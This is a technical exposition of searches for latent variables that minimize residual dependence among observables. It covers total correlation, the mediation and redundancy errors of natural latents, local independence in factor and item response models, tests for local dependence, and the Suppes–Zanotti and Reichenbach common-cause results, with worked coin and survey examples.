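# Searching for latent factors that minimize residual dependence among observables

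## Latent variables and how dependence is measured

A latent variable is a quantity that a model adds to the measured ones to account for patterns among them. For example, psychologists cannot measure extraversion directly, but they posit it because people's answers to certain questions are correlated. X1, …, Xn denote the measured quantities, or observables, and X denotes all of them together. Λ (lambda) denotes the latent variable.

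Temperature is an everyday example of a latent variable. Suppose an observer does not know the temperature of a sealed box of gas in equilibrium. If she measures a small region at the left end and finds the molecules moving fast, she should expect fast molecules at the right end too. If she had already known the temperature, the measurement on the left would have added almost nothing to her prediction for the right end. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses this example, with the caution that the independence is approximate and holds for regions that are not too close together.

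Some methods search for a variable Λ that, like temperature for the gas, makes the observables as nearly independent as possible once its value is known. Λ must also be limited in some way, because a full copy of the data would make the observables conditionally independent without summarizing anything. In *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, Karakasis and Saad (2026) trace a closely related problem through statistics, information theory, signal processing and machine learning, which studied it with few explicit connections between them. One of their examples is two microphones recording the same speaker. Each recording mixes the voice with that microphone's own noise, and the recordings depend on each other only through the voice.

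Minimizing residual dependence requires a numerical measure of dependence. Information theory provides measures that capture nonlinear relations and apply to more than two variables, whereas the correlation coefficient captures only linear relations between two variables. A pair of coins is enough to show how these measures work.

### Two coins that usually agree

Let X1 be a fair coin, and let X2 be a coin that differs from X1 with probability 0.1. Two heads and two tails then each have probability 0.45, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.05. In information theory this pair is called a doubly symmetric binary source, and Karakasis and Saad discuss it with a general error rate in place of 0.1.

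**Entropy** measures uncertainty:

H(X1) = −Σ P(x1) log₂ P(x1)

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and H(X1) is the average number of bits per outcome that the best lossless compression needs over a long run of outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits. Applying the same formula to the pair's four joint outcomes gives the joint entropy H(X1, X2) = 1.469 bits.

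Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, about one variable after one learns another:

H(X1|X2) = H(X1, X2) − H(X2) = 1.469 − 1 = 0.469 bits

The figure matches the 90% coin for a simple reason. Whichever face X2 shows, X1 agrees with it nine times in ten.

**Mutual information** is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other:

I(X1;X2) = H(X1) − H(X1|X2) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

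Mutual information is symmetric in the two variables, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. Two fair coins that disagree 10% of the time have a mutual information of about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if they always agreed.

**Conditional mutual information**, I(X1;X2|Λ), is the mutual information that remains between two variables when a third is known, averaged over the values of the third. In the gas, it is close to zero when X1 and X2 describe the two ends of the box and Λ is the temperature.

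The last of the basic measures compares two probability distributions. The **Kullback–Leibler divergence** (KL divergence) from P to Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

and it gives the average number of extra bits one spends by describing data from P with a code designed for Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q coincide. Mutual information is a special case, in which P is the true joint distribution and Q is what the joint distribution would be if the variables were independent. Two independent fair coins put probability 0.25 on each outcome, so for the pair above the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits, the same as before.

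### From two observables to many

Satosi Watanabe introduced a version for any number of variables in 1960 under the name **total correlation**:

TC(X) = Σ H(Xi) − H(X) = D( P(X) ‖ P(X1) × … × P(Xn) )

Total correlation, TC(X), is the number of extra bits needed to describe the observables separately rather than jointly. It equals mutual information when n = 2, and it is zero exactly when all the observables are independent. For the two coins, TC(X) = 0.531 bits.

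Total correlation grows with the number of observables that carry the same information. dit's *Total Correlation*, a documentation page for a Python library of information measures, computes it for copies of one fair bit and gets 1 bit for two copies and 2 bits for three. In general, n copies have n − 1 bits, because each copy after the first adds one redundant bit. Total correlation also detects dependence that does not appear in any pair of variables. If two fair coins are tossed independently and a third is set to heads exactly when the first two differ, any two of the three are independent, but any two determine the third, so the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

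### What counts as a latent

The distribution of the observables, P(X), is fixed, so choosing a latent Λ means choosing only P(Λ|X), the probability of each value of Λ given each possible outcome of the observables. Multiplying P(X) by P(Λ|X) gives the joint distribution of X and Λ, which determines every quantity involving Λ. A commenter on the blog post *natural latents the math* explains this convention by saying that, since P(X) is given, a latent is only a tool for reasoning about P(X) or representing it.

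A latent in this sense need not be a physical cause. *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) searches this way over probabilistic functions of the observables, and points out that its objective is meaningful whatever process generated the data. Measuring X1 and X2 could not establish what caused their dependence anyway. The same four probabilities can arise whether a careless machine set X2 by copying X1, set X1 by copying X2, or set both by copying an unobserved third coin.

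For two coins X and a two-valued latent Λ, four numbers specify P(Λ|X), one for each outcome of the coins. Let Λ be 1 when both coins show heads and 0 otherwise. This Λ is computed after the coins land, so it cannot have caused them to agree, but we can still ask how much of their agreement it explains.

### Mediation error

The dependence that a latent leaves among the observables, or residual dependence, is the **conditional total correlation**:

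TC(X|Λ) = Σ H(Xi|Λ) − H(X|Λ)

The conditional total correlation is the total correlation of the observables given Λ, averaged over Λ's values. It is zero exactly when the observables are independent given Λ, and for two observables it equals the conditional mutual information I(X1;X2|Λ).

When the "both heads" latent equals 1, both outcomes are known, so no dependence remains. The latent equals 0 with probability 0.55, and then the coins show two tails with probability 9/11 and each mixed outcome with probability 1/11. This is very close to the distribution of two independent coins that each land tails with probability 10/11, except that those coins would show two heads with probability 1/121, and here two heads cannot occur. The remaining dependence in this case is 0.013 bits, and averaging over both cases gives TC(X|Λ) = 0.55 × 0.013 = 0.007 bits. The latent therefore removes almost all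 of the original 0.531 bits, even though it has no causal role.

Wentworth and Lorell approach the same quantity from another side. They say that Λ mediates between the observables when the joint distribution factors as P(Λ) × P(X1|Λ) × … × P(Xn|Λ), so that each observable depends on the others only through Λ. Real data rarely factor exactly. The **mediation error** is therefore the KL divergence from the true joint distribution of X and Λ to the factored one. Writing the true joint distribution as P(Λ)P(X|Λ), one can cancel P(Λ) from numerator and denominator:

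mediation error = average of log₂ [ P(X|Λ) / (P(X1|Λ) × … × P(Xn|Λ)) ]

The average of −log₂ P(X|Λ) is H(X|Λ), and the average of −log₂ P(Xi|Λ) is H(Xi|Λ), so the right-hand side is Σ H(Xi|Λ) − H(X|Λ), which is TC(X|Λ). The blog post *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* states this equivalence explicitly. A constant latent carries no information, so its mediation error is the full TC(X).

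### The identity behind the search

Ver Steeg and Galstyan measure how well a latent explains the data by the drop in total correlation, TC(X) − TC(X|Λ). Substituting the two definitions and grouping the terms gives

TC(X) − TC(X|Λ) = Σ [H(Xi) − H(Xi|Λ)] − [H(X) − H(X|Λ)]

Each bracket is a mutual information, so

**TC(X) − TC(X|Λ) = Σ I(Xi;Λ) − I(X;Λ)**

The sum on the right adds up the information that Λ carries about each observable separately, so it counts a bit shared by k observables k times. The last term subtracts the information that Λ carries about the observables jointly, which includes that bit only once. Recording the bit therefore yields a net gain of k − 1 bits. For n copies of a single fair bit, a latent equal to that bit gains n − 1 bits, which is all of the total correlation.

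The drop in total correlation from conditioning on a latent equals the sum of the latent's mutual information with each observable, minus its mutual information with all of them jointly. Detail found in only one observable adds equally to both terms and cancels, so a latent can encode any amount of it without a worse score.

The net result can also be negative. Suppose that Λ records only whether the two coins agree. Neither coin alone gives any information about Λ, so both terms of the sum are zero, while Λ carries 0.469 bits of information about the pair. The drop is −0.469 bits, so knowing Λ increases the dependence. Given Λ, each coin determines the other, and the residual dependence is one bit.

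| Bits, rounded | Λ = "both heads" | Λ = "the coins agree" |
|---|---|---|
| I(X1;Λ), and the same for X2 | 0.758 | 0 |
| I(X;Λ) | 0.993 | 0.469 |
| Drop in total correlation | 0.524 | −0.469 |
| Mediation error, TC(X\|Λ) | 0.007 | 1 |
| Redundancy error, for either coin | 0.234 | 0.469 |

### Redundancy error

The last row of the table measures whether one could recover the latent from any single observable. In the gas one can, since a thermometer reading at either end gives the temperature of the whole box. The theory of natural latents requires both this recovery error and the mediation error to be low, and it has two versions of the recovery error.

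The stochastic redundancy error, I(Λ; the rest|Xi), is the information that the other observables add about Λ once Xi is known. The deterministic redundancy error, H(Λ|Xi), is all the uncertainty about Λ that remains once Xi is known. Each observable has its own error, and a latent does well only if all of them are small. For "both heads", the two versions agree. If X1 shows tails, Λ is certainly 0, and if X1 shows heads, Λ is 1 nine times in ten. This leaves 0.5 × 0.469 = 0.234 bits of uncertainty on average, all of which X2 would remove.

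They come apart when the latent contains noise of its own. The exact relation is

H(Λ|Xi) = I(Λ; the rest|Xi) + H(Λ|X)

where H(Λ|X) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains even after one has seen every observable. Append the result of an unrelated fair coin toss to "both heads", and H(Λ|X) goes from 0 to 1 bit. The deterministic error rises by 1 bit with it, to 1.234, while the stochastic error stays at 0.234 and the mediation error at 0.007.

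The blog post *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* describes the division of labour between the two conditions: a latent that mediates contains essentially all the information that parts of the data have in common, and a redundant latent contains essentially nothing else. Redundancy error thus catches the private detail that mediation error lets through, because a detail found in X1 alone is one that X2 cannot supply. The sum from the identity turns up here again. Adding the deterministic errors over all n observables gives

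Σ H(Λ|Xi) = n H(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ)

so at a given entropy of the latent, more information about the single observables means less redundancy error.

Redundancy error depends heavily on how one divides the data into observables. Wentworth and Lorell take 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. The rolls are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. But a single roll is poor evidence of the bias, so the redundancy error is large when each roll is its own observable. They suggest treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another. Either half then gives approximately the same estimate of the bias, so the redundancy error is smaller.

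The choice between deterministic and stochastic redundancy errors matters most for latents that vary continuously, such as temperature. Karakasis and Saad recall that a continuous variable has infinite entropy, because the number of bits needed to specify it grows without bound as it is rounded to finer steps. One region of the gas determines the temperature only to within some margin, so H(Λ|Xi) also grows without bound, however narrow the margin. The deterministic error for temperature therefore has a definite value only once a step size is chosen, whereas the stochastic error can stay small without any rounding.

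## Local independence in factor, latent class and item response models

Psychologists and sociologists looked for latents with zero mediation error long before anyone measured that error in bits. They call the condition **local independence**, meaning that among people with the same value of the latent, the answers to different questions are independent.

The observables are usually test or survey questions, which psychometricians call items, and the latent is usually a trait such as reading ability. Charles Spearman argued in 1904 that scores on different mental tests correlate because they all depend on one general intelligence. Paul Lazarsfeld introduced latent classes for survey answers in 1950, and Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 textbook on mental test scores brought the assumption of local independence into educational testing.

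Lazarsfeld and Neil Henry illustrated local independence with 1,000 people and two magazines, A and B:

| | Read both | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 more educated people | 240 | 160 | 60 | 40 |
| 500 less educated people | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 |
| Everyone | 260 | 240 | 140 | 360 |

In the whole sample, 52% of A's readers also read B, compared with 28% of the people who do not read A, and the mutual information between the two answers is 0.044 bits. Among the 500 more educated people, 80% read A and 60% read B. If the two were independent in this group, 48% would read both, and 240 people (48%) do. Among the less educated, 20% read each magazine and 20 people (4%) read both, which also matches independence, so education accounts for all of the dependence. Here the researcher knows each person's education, but usually she has only the answers and needs a model to infer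 the latent variable from them.

### Three models built on the assumption

The **one-factor model** descends from Spearman's work. Each observable is a noisy linear reading of the trait:

Xi = ai Λ + ei

The trait and the items have mean 0 and variance 1. The loading ai is item i's correlation with the trait. The noise terms ei are normally distributed, independent of the trait and of each other, and have variance 1 − ai². Items correlate only through the trait, so the correlation between two items i and j is ai × aj. The covariance matrix of the items is aaᵀ + D, where a is the vector of loadings and D is the diagonal matrix of noise variances.

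Suppose three items have loadings 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The implied correlations are

r12 = 0.56, r13 = 0.48, r23 = 0.42

A researcher who has only these correlations can recover the loadings. Since r12 × r13 equals a1² × a2 × a3, dividing it by r23 = a2 × a3 leaves a1². So a1² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64 and a1 = 0.8. The same calculation gives a2² = 0.49 and a3² = 0.36. Reversing all three signs fits equally well and only reverses the direction of the scale. For normally distributed observables, total correlation equals −½ log₂ of the determinant of the correlation matrix. The determinant here is 0.505, so TC(X) = 0.492 bits, and TC(X|Λ) = 0.

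Three items barely test the model, because three loadings can fit almost any three correlations. The exceptions are correlations that imply impossible loadings. If r23 were 0.10, for example, a1² would be 2.69, but a1 is itself a correlation and cannot exceed 1. With a fourth item, the products r12 × r34, r13 × r24 and r14 × r23 must be equal, since each is the product of all four loadings. Spearman and his followers tested his theory with equalities of this kind.

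In a **latent class model**, Λ is a category, such as a type of voter, and class k contains a share πk of the population:

P(X) = Σ πk × P(X1|Λ=k) × … × P(Xn|Λ=k), summed over the classes k

Statisticians usually fit the latent class model by expectation-maximization (EM), which starts from guessed class sizes and answer probabilities and alternates two steps. The E-step computes P(Λ|X), the probability that each person belongs to each class given their answers. The M-step treats those probabilities as fractional memberships and re-estimates the class sizes and answer probabilities by weighted counting. The likelihood of the data never decreases from one round to the next, but EM can stop at a local maximum, so researchers run it from several starting points.

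If the current guess in the magazine example is that the classes are the two education groups, a reader of both magazines has weight 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the more educated class and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 for the other. Her membership is therefore 92% in the first class and 8% in the second. Averaging such memberships over all 1,000 people again gives class sizes of one half, so EM stays at this solution. It would also stay at many others, because the model has five free parameters and a two-by-two table has only three free numbers.

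The two coins that agree 90% of the time show the same ambiguity. In one two-class model, X1 and X2 each copy a hidden fair coin with a 5.3% error rate. In another, Λ is X1 itself and X2 copies it with a 10% error rate. Both models fit perfectly and have zero mediation error. With three yes/no items, the two-class model has seven parameters, the same as the number of free probabilities in the data.

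The **two-parameter item response model** has a continuous trait and yes/no answers:

P(Xi=1|Λ=t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ai (t − bi)))

Here bi is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a person answers correctly half the time. The discrimination ai sets how steeply the curve rises (*Spatial Dependencies in Item Response Theory*, 2025). A person whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly if ai = 1 and an 88% chance if ai = 2. Requiring every item to have the same discrimination gives the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960.

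The item response model is close to the factor model. If each answer has an underlying continuous score that follows the one-factor model, and the answer is correct when the score passes a threshold, then the probability of a correct answer is an S-shaped function of the trait. This function uses the cumulative normal distribution instead of the logistic formula. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses this construction to fit factor models to AI systems' benchmark results.

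EM can also fit this model once a grid of points replaces the continuous trait. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) treats 48 sampled answers to a prompt as the people and the criteria on which a judge passes or fails each answer as the items. Its grid has 61 points from −4 to 4, so the E-step is the same as for a latent class model with 61 classes in which the success probabilities for each criterion must lie on one S-shaped curve.

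### Measuring the dependence left over

Fitting one of these models does not ensure that local independence holds in the data. In factor analysis, the usual check is to subtract the correlations implied by the model from the observed ones and examine the residuals. For item response models, Wendy Yen proposed an index called Q3 in 1984. *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) describes it as probably the index most often reported in published Rasch analyses.

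Q3 for a pair of items is the correlation between their residuals across people. A residual is a person's actual score on an item minus the score predicted from their estimated trait. Someone with a 73% chance of success has a residual of 0.27 after a correct answer and −0.73 after a wrong one.

Even under perfect local independence, Q3 averages slightly below zero because the same answers are used to estimate the trait and compute the residuals. The usual estimate in the Rasch model makes a person's predicted total score equal their actual total, so their residuals sum to zero. If n variables have equal variances and always sum to zero, their average correlation is −1/(n − 1). This gives −0.125 for nine items and −0.045 for 23, close to the averages of −0.12 and −0.044 in two questionnaires of those lengths, described below.

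Wen-Hung Chen and David Thissen proposed indexes in 1997 that work on the table of counts for each pair of items. They compare the observed count O in each cell with the count E that the fitted model predicts:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E and G² = 2 Σ O ln(O/E)

G² equals 2 ln 2 times the number of people times the KL divergence, in bits, from the observed table to the predicted one. For the magazines, a model with no latent predicts 200 readers of both, 300 of A only, 200 of B only and 300 of neither, which gives X² = 60 and G² = 60.7. Adding education as the latent brings both to zero. When local independence holds, X² and G² approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so they exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

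Factor analysts have a similar test, the modification index. It estimates how much the fit would improve if one off-diagonal entry of D, the noise covariance of one pair of observables, were not fixed at zero. *AI Cartography* derives it as a formal test for local dependence.

### How large a residual correlation has to be

Researchers have used Q3 cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7 to flag local dependence. Christensen and colleagues found little justification for any of them, so they simulated data from the Rasch model to see how large Q3 becomes by chance. They varied the number of items (10, 15 or 20), the number of people (200 to 1,000 in steps of 50), the number of answer categories (two or four) and the average trait level (0 or 2). For each of the 204 combinations, they generated 10,000 data sets, estimated the item and person parameters in each, and recorded the largest Q3 among the item pairs.

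The largest Q3 values arising by chance fell as the sample grew and rose with the number of items, while the average trait level made little difference. Subtracting the average residual correlation from the largest one, as Ida Marais had suggested, gave an adjusted index that depended less on the number of items. Under the simulated conditions, an adjusted value above 0.2 appeared to indicate dependence, and a value above 0.3 was unlikely for independent items. Because none of the simulated data contained real dependence, the study measured false alarms but not how often the index misses dependent pairs.

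They also applied the method to teachers' ratings of 566 Danish schoolchildren on nine hyperactivity and impulsivity items. The pair "blurts out answers" and "difficulty awaiting turn" had the largest Q3, at 0.34, and an adjusted value of 0.46. In 10,000 data sets simulated from the estimated item and child parameters, the largest Q3 exceeded 0.24 in 1% of cases. For a single pair chosen in advance, the 5% cut-off was only about 0.06, because the researcher is not picking the largest of 36 values. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* also sets its threshold from simulated replicates that satisfy local independence.

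Fixed cut-offs remain common nonetheless. *Confirmation of unidimensionality of the Dermatology Life Quality Index (DLQI)*, which uses data from 3,408 patients, flags pairs with a G² index above 10 or a Q3 above 0.20. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), which applies item response models to AI benchmarks, treats average Q3 values of 0.004 and 0.002 on two of them as a sign that local independence holds reasonably well. Averages are weak evidence, because fitting the trait pushes the average towards zero in any long test. The share of extreme pairs is more informative. Adjusted Q3 values were above 0.20 for 1% of pairs on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, and 0.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

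### What data can refute without a fitted curve

All of these indexes depend on the fitted curve, so a curve of the wrong shape can produce residual correlations by itself. *Testing the Conditional Independence and Monotonicity Assumptions of Item Response Theory* (Rosenbaum, 1984) derives a consequence of local independence that holds for curves of any shape, provided they never fall as the trait rises. *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models* (Holland and Rosenbaum, 1986) extends this property, which Holland and Rosenbaum call **conditional association**, to a broad class of models with a single trait.

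Divide the items into two sets, Y and Z. Let f and g be any functions of the answers in Y that never decrease when an answer rises, and let h be any function of the answers in Z. Then

Cov( f(Y), g(Y) | h(Z) ) ≥ 0

The proof splits this covariance into two parts. Among people with the same trait value, the answers in Y are independent of each other and of Z, and two increasing functions of independent variables cannot covary negatively. Between people with different trait values, the averages of f and g both rise with the trait, so they cannot covary negatively either. The second part needs a single trait, because with two traits the averages of f and g could move in opposite directions.

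The three coins from the discussion of total correlation, where the third shows heads exactly when the first two differ, violate this condition. Checking the coins in pairs reveals no violation, but when the third coin shows heads, one of the first two is always heads and the other tails. With heads scored as 1 and tails as 0, the covariance of the first two coins in those tosses is −0.25, which rules out every model with one trait, rising curves and local independence.

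A complete test of conditional association is impractical because twenty yes/no items have more than a million possible answer patterns, most of which never occur in a realistic sample. Researchers therefore check only a few consequences of conditional association. *Incomplete Tests of Conditional Association for the Assessment of Model Assumptions* warns that checks on pairs of items can miss violations that partial correlations reveal.

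A test in which half the items measure one trait and half measure an unrelated one would pass the simplest check, since no pair of items covaries negatively. Rosenbaum's approach can detect the second trait by comparing people with the same total score on the remaining items. Among these people, those high on one trait tend to be low on the other, so items from different halves tend to covary negatively.

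### Essential independence

Strict local independence is implausible for most real tests. *A New Item Response Theory Modeling Approach with Applications to Unidimensionality Assessment* (Stout, 1989) gives the example of a reading test with five questions on each passage. Someone who already knows the subject of a passage has an advantage on all five questions, whatever her reading ability. Restoring local independence seems to require a separate latent variable for each passage as well as one for reading ability, though most people would say that the test measures one thing.

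Stout replaced the assumption with **essential independence**. Take the average size of the covariance over all pairs of items, at a fixed value t of the latent:

average of |Cov(Xi, Xj | Λ=t)| over all pairs i < j

Essential independence holds if this average goes to zero as the test grows longer. Stout's formal definition concerns every subtest that keeps at least a fixed share of the items. He argues that the two versions agree for realistic tests, but he does not prove it. In a reading test with N questions, a fraction 4/(N − 1) of the pairs share a passage, or 8% for 50 questions and 4% for 100, so the condition holds with reading ability as the only latent variable. It fails for a mathematics test in which every tenth question is verbal and the verbal questions covary at a fixed level of mathematical ability, because they remain a tenth of the test as it grows.

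Given the trait, the variance of a person's average score is at most 1/(4N) plus the average covariance. Both terms approach zero as the test gets longer, so the average score can determine the trait to any desired precision. Stout proves that essential independence with one trait is the condition for such estimation, and that the trait is then unique apart from the choice of scale. Junker's *Conditional Association, Essential Independence and Monotone Unidimensional Item Response Models* (1993) examines Stout's approach together with Holland and Rosenbaum's.

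Essential independence does not imply a low mediation error. Given reading ability, the passages are independent, so the dependence left within each passage adds up. If each passage contributes 0.05 bits, TC(X|Λ) is 0.5 bits for ten passages and 5 bits for a hundred, even as the average covariance shrinks towards zero.

### Ignoring the dependence, and the repairs

For a test of fixed length, asking several questions about the same passage makes the total score less precise. Suppose each passage has five questions whose residuals correlate at 0.2. The variance of the sum of those five residuals is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times what local independence implies, so the true standard error of the total score is 34% larger than the model's figure. Adding more five-question passages does not reduce this percentage.

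Ignored dependence can also change what the latent means. In the earlier example with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, if items 2 and 3 share a passage that raises their correlation from 0.42 to 0.55, the recovery formula gives loadings of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.69. The fit is perfect, so the problem doesn't show up in the residuals, but the latent has moved towards whatever items 2 and 3 have in common. The estimated reliability, the share of the total score's variance that comes from the trait, is 0.77, but the true value is 0.71. Christensen and colleagues also list inflated reliability among the main consequences of local dependence.

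Some dependence comes from the content of the questions. A person who can walk several miles can also walk one, so questions about these two distances cannot be independent given general mobility. Researchers often delete one item of such a pair or merge the two into a single item with more answer categories. For the Danish ratings, merging the two flagged pairs gave better fit and more information about the trait than deleting items. *Translation, cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the age-friendly cities and communities*, a Swedish study of a 23-item questionnaire, found 22 dependent pairs among 253, with residual correlations of up to 0.84. In all but one of the 22 pairs, both items covered the same topic, so the study merged the items into nine groups, one for each topic.

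The content of the items can also be a reason not to repair local dependence. In *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument*, which describes a questionnaire for women with breast cancer, two questions about numbness, one at rest and one during activity, had an adjusted Q3 of 0.70. The researchers judged that the questions covered distinct problems, which is a reason to ask both but does not make the answers independent given the trait.

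A **testlet model** keeps every item and adds a latent variable for each passage. In the two-parameter formula, t becomes t + u, where u is the person's advantage or disadvantage on that passage. A bifactor model similarly gives each item one loading on the general trait and another on its group's factor. Latent trees extend this idea by arranging many latent variables in a hierarchy.

Other models leave the extra dependence among the items themselves. *A Fused Latent and Graphical Model for Multivariate Binary Data* (2016) combines a small number of traits with direct links between a few pairs of items. With one trait, a model of this kind has the form

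P(x|Λ=t) ∝ exp( Σ xi (ai t + ci) + Σ sij xi xj )

where ci sets how easy item i is, and sij is zero for most pairs. If every link is zero, the answers are independent given the trait. Penalties in the fitting procedure keep both the number of traits and the number of links small. The paper applies the method to a revised version of Eysenck's personality questionnaire, and Ver Steeg and Galstyan also tried their search on a personality survey.

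Lee and Gu (2026), in *Beyond Local Independence*, extend the latent class model by letting answers depend on each other within blocks of items. The blocks are the same for every class, but the links between items inside them can differ. Their procedure first clusters people into classes, then estimates correlations within each class to find the blocks, and finally estimates the links within each block. In data from the American National Election Studies, the blocks included groups of questions on political engagement and on racism. In genetic data, the method found blocks of dependent markers, as expected, since nearby markers tend to be inherited together.

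*Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) describes a school of psychometrics that explains all the dependence among items by their effects on each other, without a trait as a cause. Its standard model, the Ising model from physics, is the formula above without the trait. The two explanations can predict identical data. The average of exp(ts) over a standard normal t is exp(s²/2). If s = Σ ai xi, then s²/2 contains a term ai aj xi xj for every pair of items. A network with links sij = ai × aj therefore gives the same answer probabilities as a locally independent model with one trait and two-parameter curves, although the trait in that model need not be normally distributed.

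The three-item example has the same ambiguity. Loadings of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.69 without any link produce the same correlations as loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with a link between items 2 and 3. *Projection of multidimensional count data IRT models and their empirical indistinguishability* (2026) extends a related result by Edward Ip to items that record counts. A model with several traits and a model with one trait plus local dependence can have identical means and covariances, so a researcher cannot use those statistics to decide whether to add a second trait or a direct link.

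## Trivial latents and the limits that rule them out

Psychometric models restrict the latent in advance, so data can refute them. For example, a model may allow only one number per person and require the probability of a positive response to each item to rise with that number. Without any restriction, a search for low mediation error always succeeds, because the latent can be a full copy of the data. If Λ = X, then Λ determines every observable, so H(X|Λ), every H(Xi|Λ), and TC(X|Λ) are zero. For a test with twenty yes/no items, this latent is the complete answer sheet, which can take up to 1,048,576 values.

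A latent that copies all but one of the observables also leaves no residual dependence, because only one observable remains uncertain. For a pair, copying either one is enough.

### The Suppes–Zanotti theorem

In *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible*, Suppes and Zanotti (1981) proved that, for two-valued variables X1, …, Xn, some variable Λ makes them conditionally independent exactly when they have a joint distribution.

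If such a Λ exists, averaging the product P(X1|Λ) × … × P(Xn|Λ) over the values of Λ gives a joint distribution. For the converse, Suppes and Zanotti split the space of possibilities into 2ⁿ cells, one for each combination of values. They number the cells and let Λ be the number of the cell that occurs. Every Xi is constant within a cell, and constants are independent of each other. Suppes, de Barros and Oas (1998), in *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples*, state the theorem for any finite or continuous variables and call the construction "purely mathematical".

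A search for latents starts from a known P(X), so a latent with zero mediation error always exists. A joint distribution can fail to exist only if nobody can observe all the variables together. For example, suppose someone can look at only two of three coins at a time, and whichever two she picks always disagree. If heads counts as 1 and tails as −1, the products of the three pairs add up to 3 when all the coins agree and to −1 otherwise, so the average of this sum cannot be below −1. The observed pairs would give −3, so no joint distribution fits them. Quantum mechanics predicts such conflicts, which is why physicists are interested in the theorem.

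### What this does to the common cause

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, an earlier common cause accounts for the correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives figures for his example of a travelling theatre company. The leading man and the leading lady are each seriously ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. The cause is tainted food, which they share on 10% of nights and which raises each actor's risk of illness from 10% to 80%.

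Reichenbach required that two events A and B be independent both given their common cause C and given its absence. He also required that C make each event more probable.

Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó (2008) point out in *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause* that A itself meets all four conditions. Let C be A, the leading man's illness. Given C he is certainly ill, and without C he is certainly well, so in neither case can his health vary with hers. C also raises the probability of both illnesses. The conditions therefore cannot distinguish a common cause from a copy of one of the effects.

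Hofer-Szabó and colleagues then exclude such copies and look for "proper" common causes. For any positively correlated pair of events A and B, they find a family of probabilities that such a cause C could have. One can choose P(A|C) and P(B|C) freely within certain bounds, which determines the other probabilities. If A and B are heads on the two coins that agree 90% of the time, both values can lie anywhere from 0.9 to 1. Setting both to 1 gives an event C with probability 4/9. When C occurs, both coins show heads, and when it does not, each coin independently lands heads with probability 0.1. C is the "both heads" latent with a little noise, because it occurs in 80 out of 81 cases of two heads and never otherwise. The noise reduces the mediation error from 0.007 bits to zero.

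They also prove that any classical probability space can be enlarged to contain a proper common cause for each of any finite set of correlations. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry concludes that nobody can falsify Reichenbach's principle if it requires only the four conditions, since a defender can always appeal to a hidden cause. *Causation, Measurement Relevance and No-conspiracy in EPR* (2009) argues that the enlargement result shows only that common causes cannot be ruled out. Physical or causal evidence for C has to come from somewhere else.

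The same paper notes that one event cannot always be the common cause of several different correlations. Conditioning on a full copy of the data makes every pair of observables independent, but the copy may have many values, while an event has only two (it occurs or it does not). When the number of values is limited, a shared cause may not exist, so positing one becomes a claim about the data.

### Three trivial latents on the two coins

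A constant latent is the opposite extreme from a full copy. The table compares both of them with a copy of X1:

| Bits, rounded | Constant | Copy of X1 | Full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation error | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy error for X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Redundancy error for X2 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Sum of the errors | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.938 |

The coins determine all three latents, so the stochastic and deterministic redundancy errors are equal for each latent. Either coin determines the constant, but the constant leaves all of the dependence between the coins in place. The copy of X1 removes the dependence, but X2 leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the copy. The full copy has this error for both coins, because each coin leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other.

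The sum for the copy of X1 is only slightly below the 0.476 bits of the "both heads" latent. For two fair coins, the constant's mediation error and the copy's redundancy error add up to 1 bit, since I(X1;X2) + H(X1|X2) = H(X1). The constant therefore has the lower sum when the coins disagree more than about 11% of the time.

### A case where only the full copy works

Two coins need only a two-valued latent. The three coins from earlier, where X3 shows whether the first two differ (X3 = X1 xor X2), need a four-valued latent, although their total correlation is only 1 bit.

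The triple has four possible outcomes, 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability 1/4. Suppose the coins are independent given Λ. If two outcomes are possible at the same value of Λ, then so is any triple that takes each entry from one or the other. For example, if 000 and 011 were both possible, 001 would be too, but it violates the XOR rule. The same happens with every other pair, because any two of the four outcomes differ in exactly two places. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one outcome, so H(X|Λ) = 0 and I(X;Λ) = H(X) = 2 bits.

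Removing 1 bit of dependence thus requires a latent that determines all the data. With n coins, of which the last records whether the number of heads among the others is odd, the same argument shows that the latent needs n − 1 bits to remove that 1 bit of dependence. *Causality and Symmetry* proves a similar theorem: if two variables have a strict negative correlation, any latent that makes them independent must determine both.

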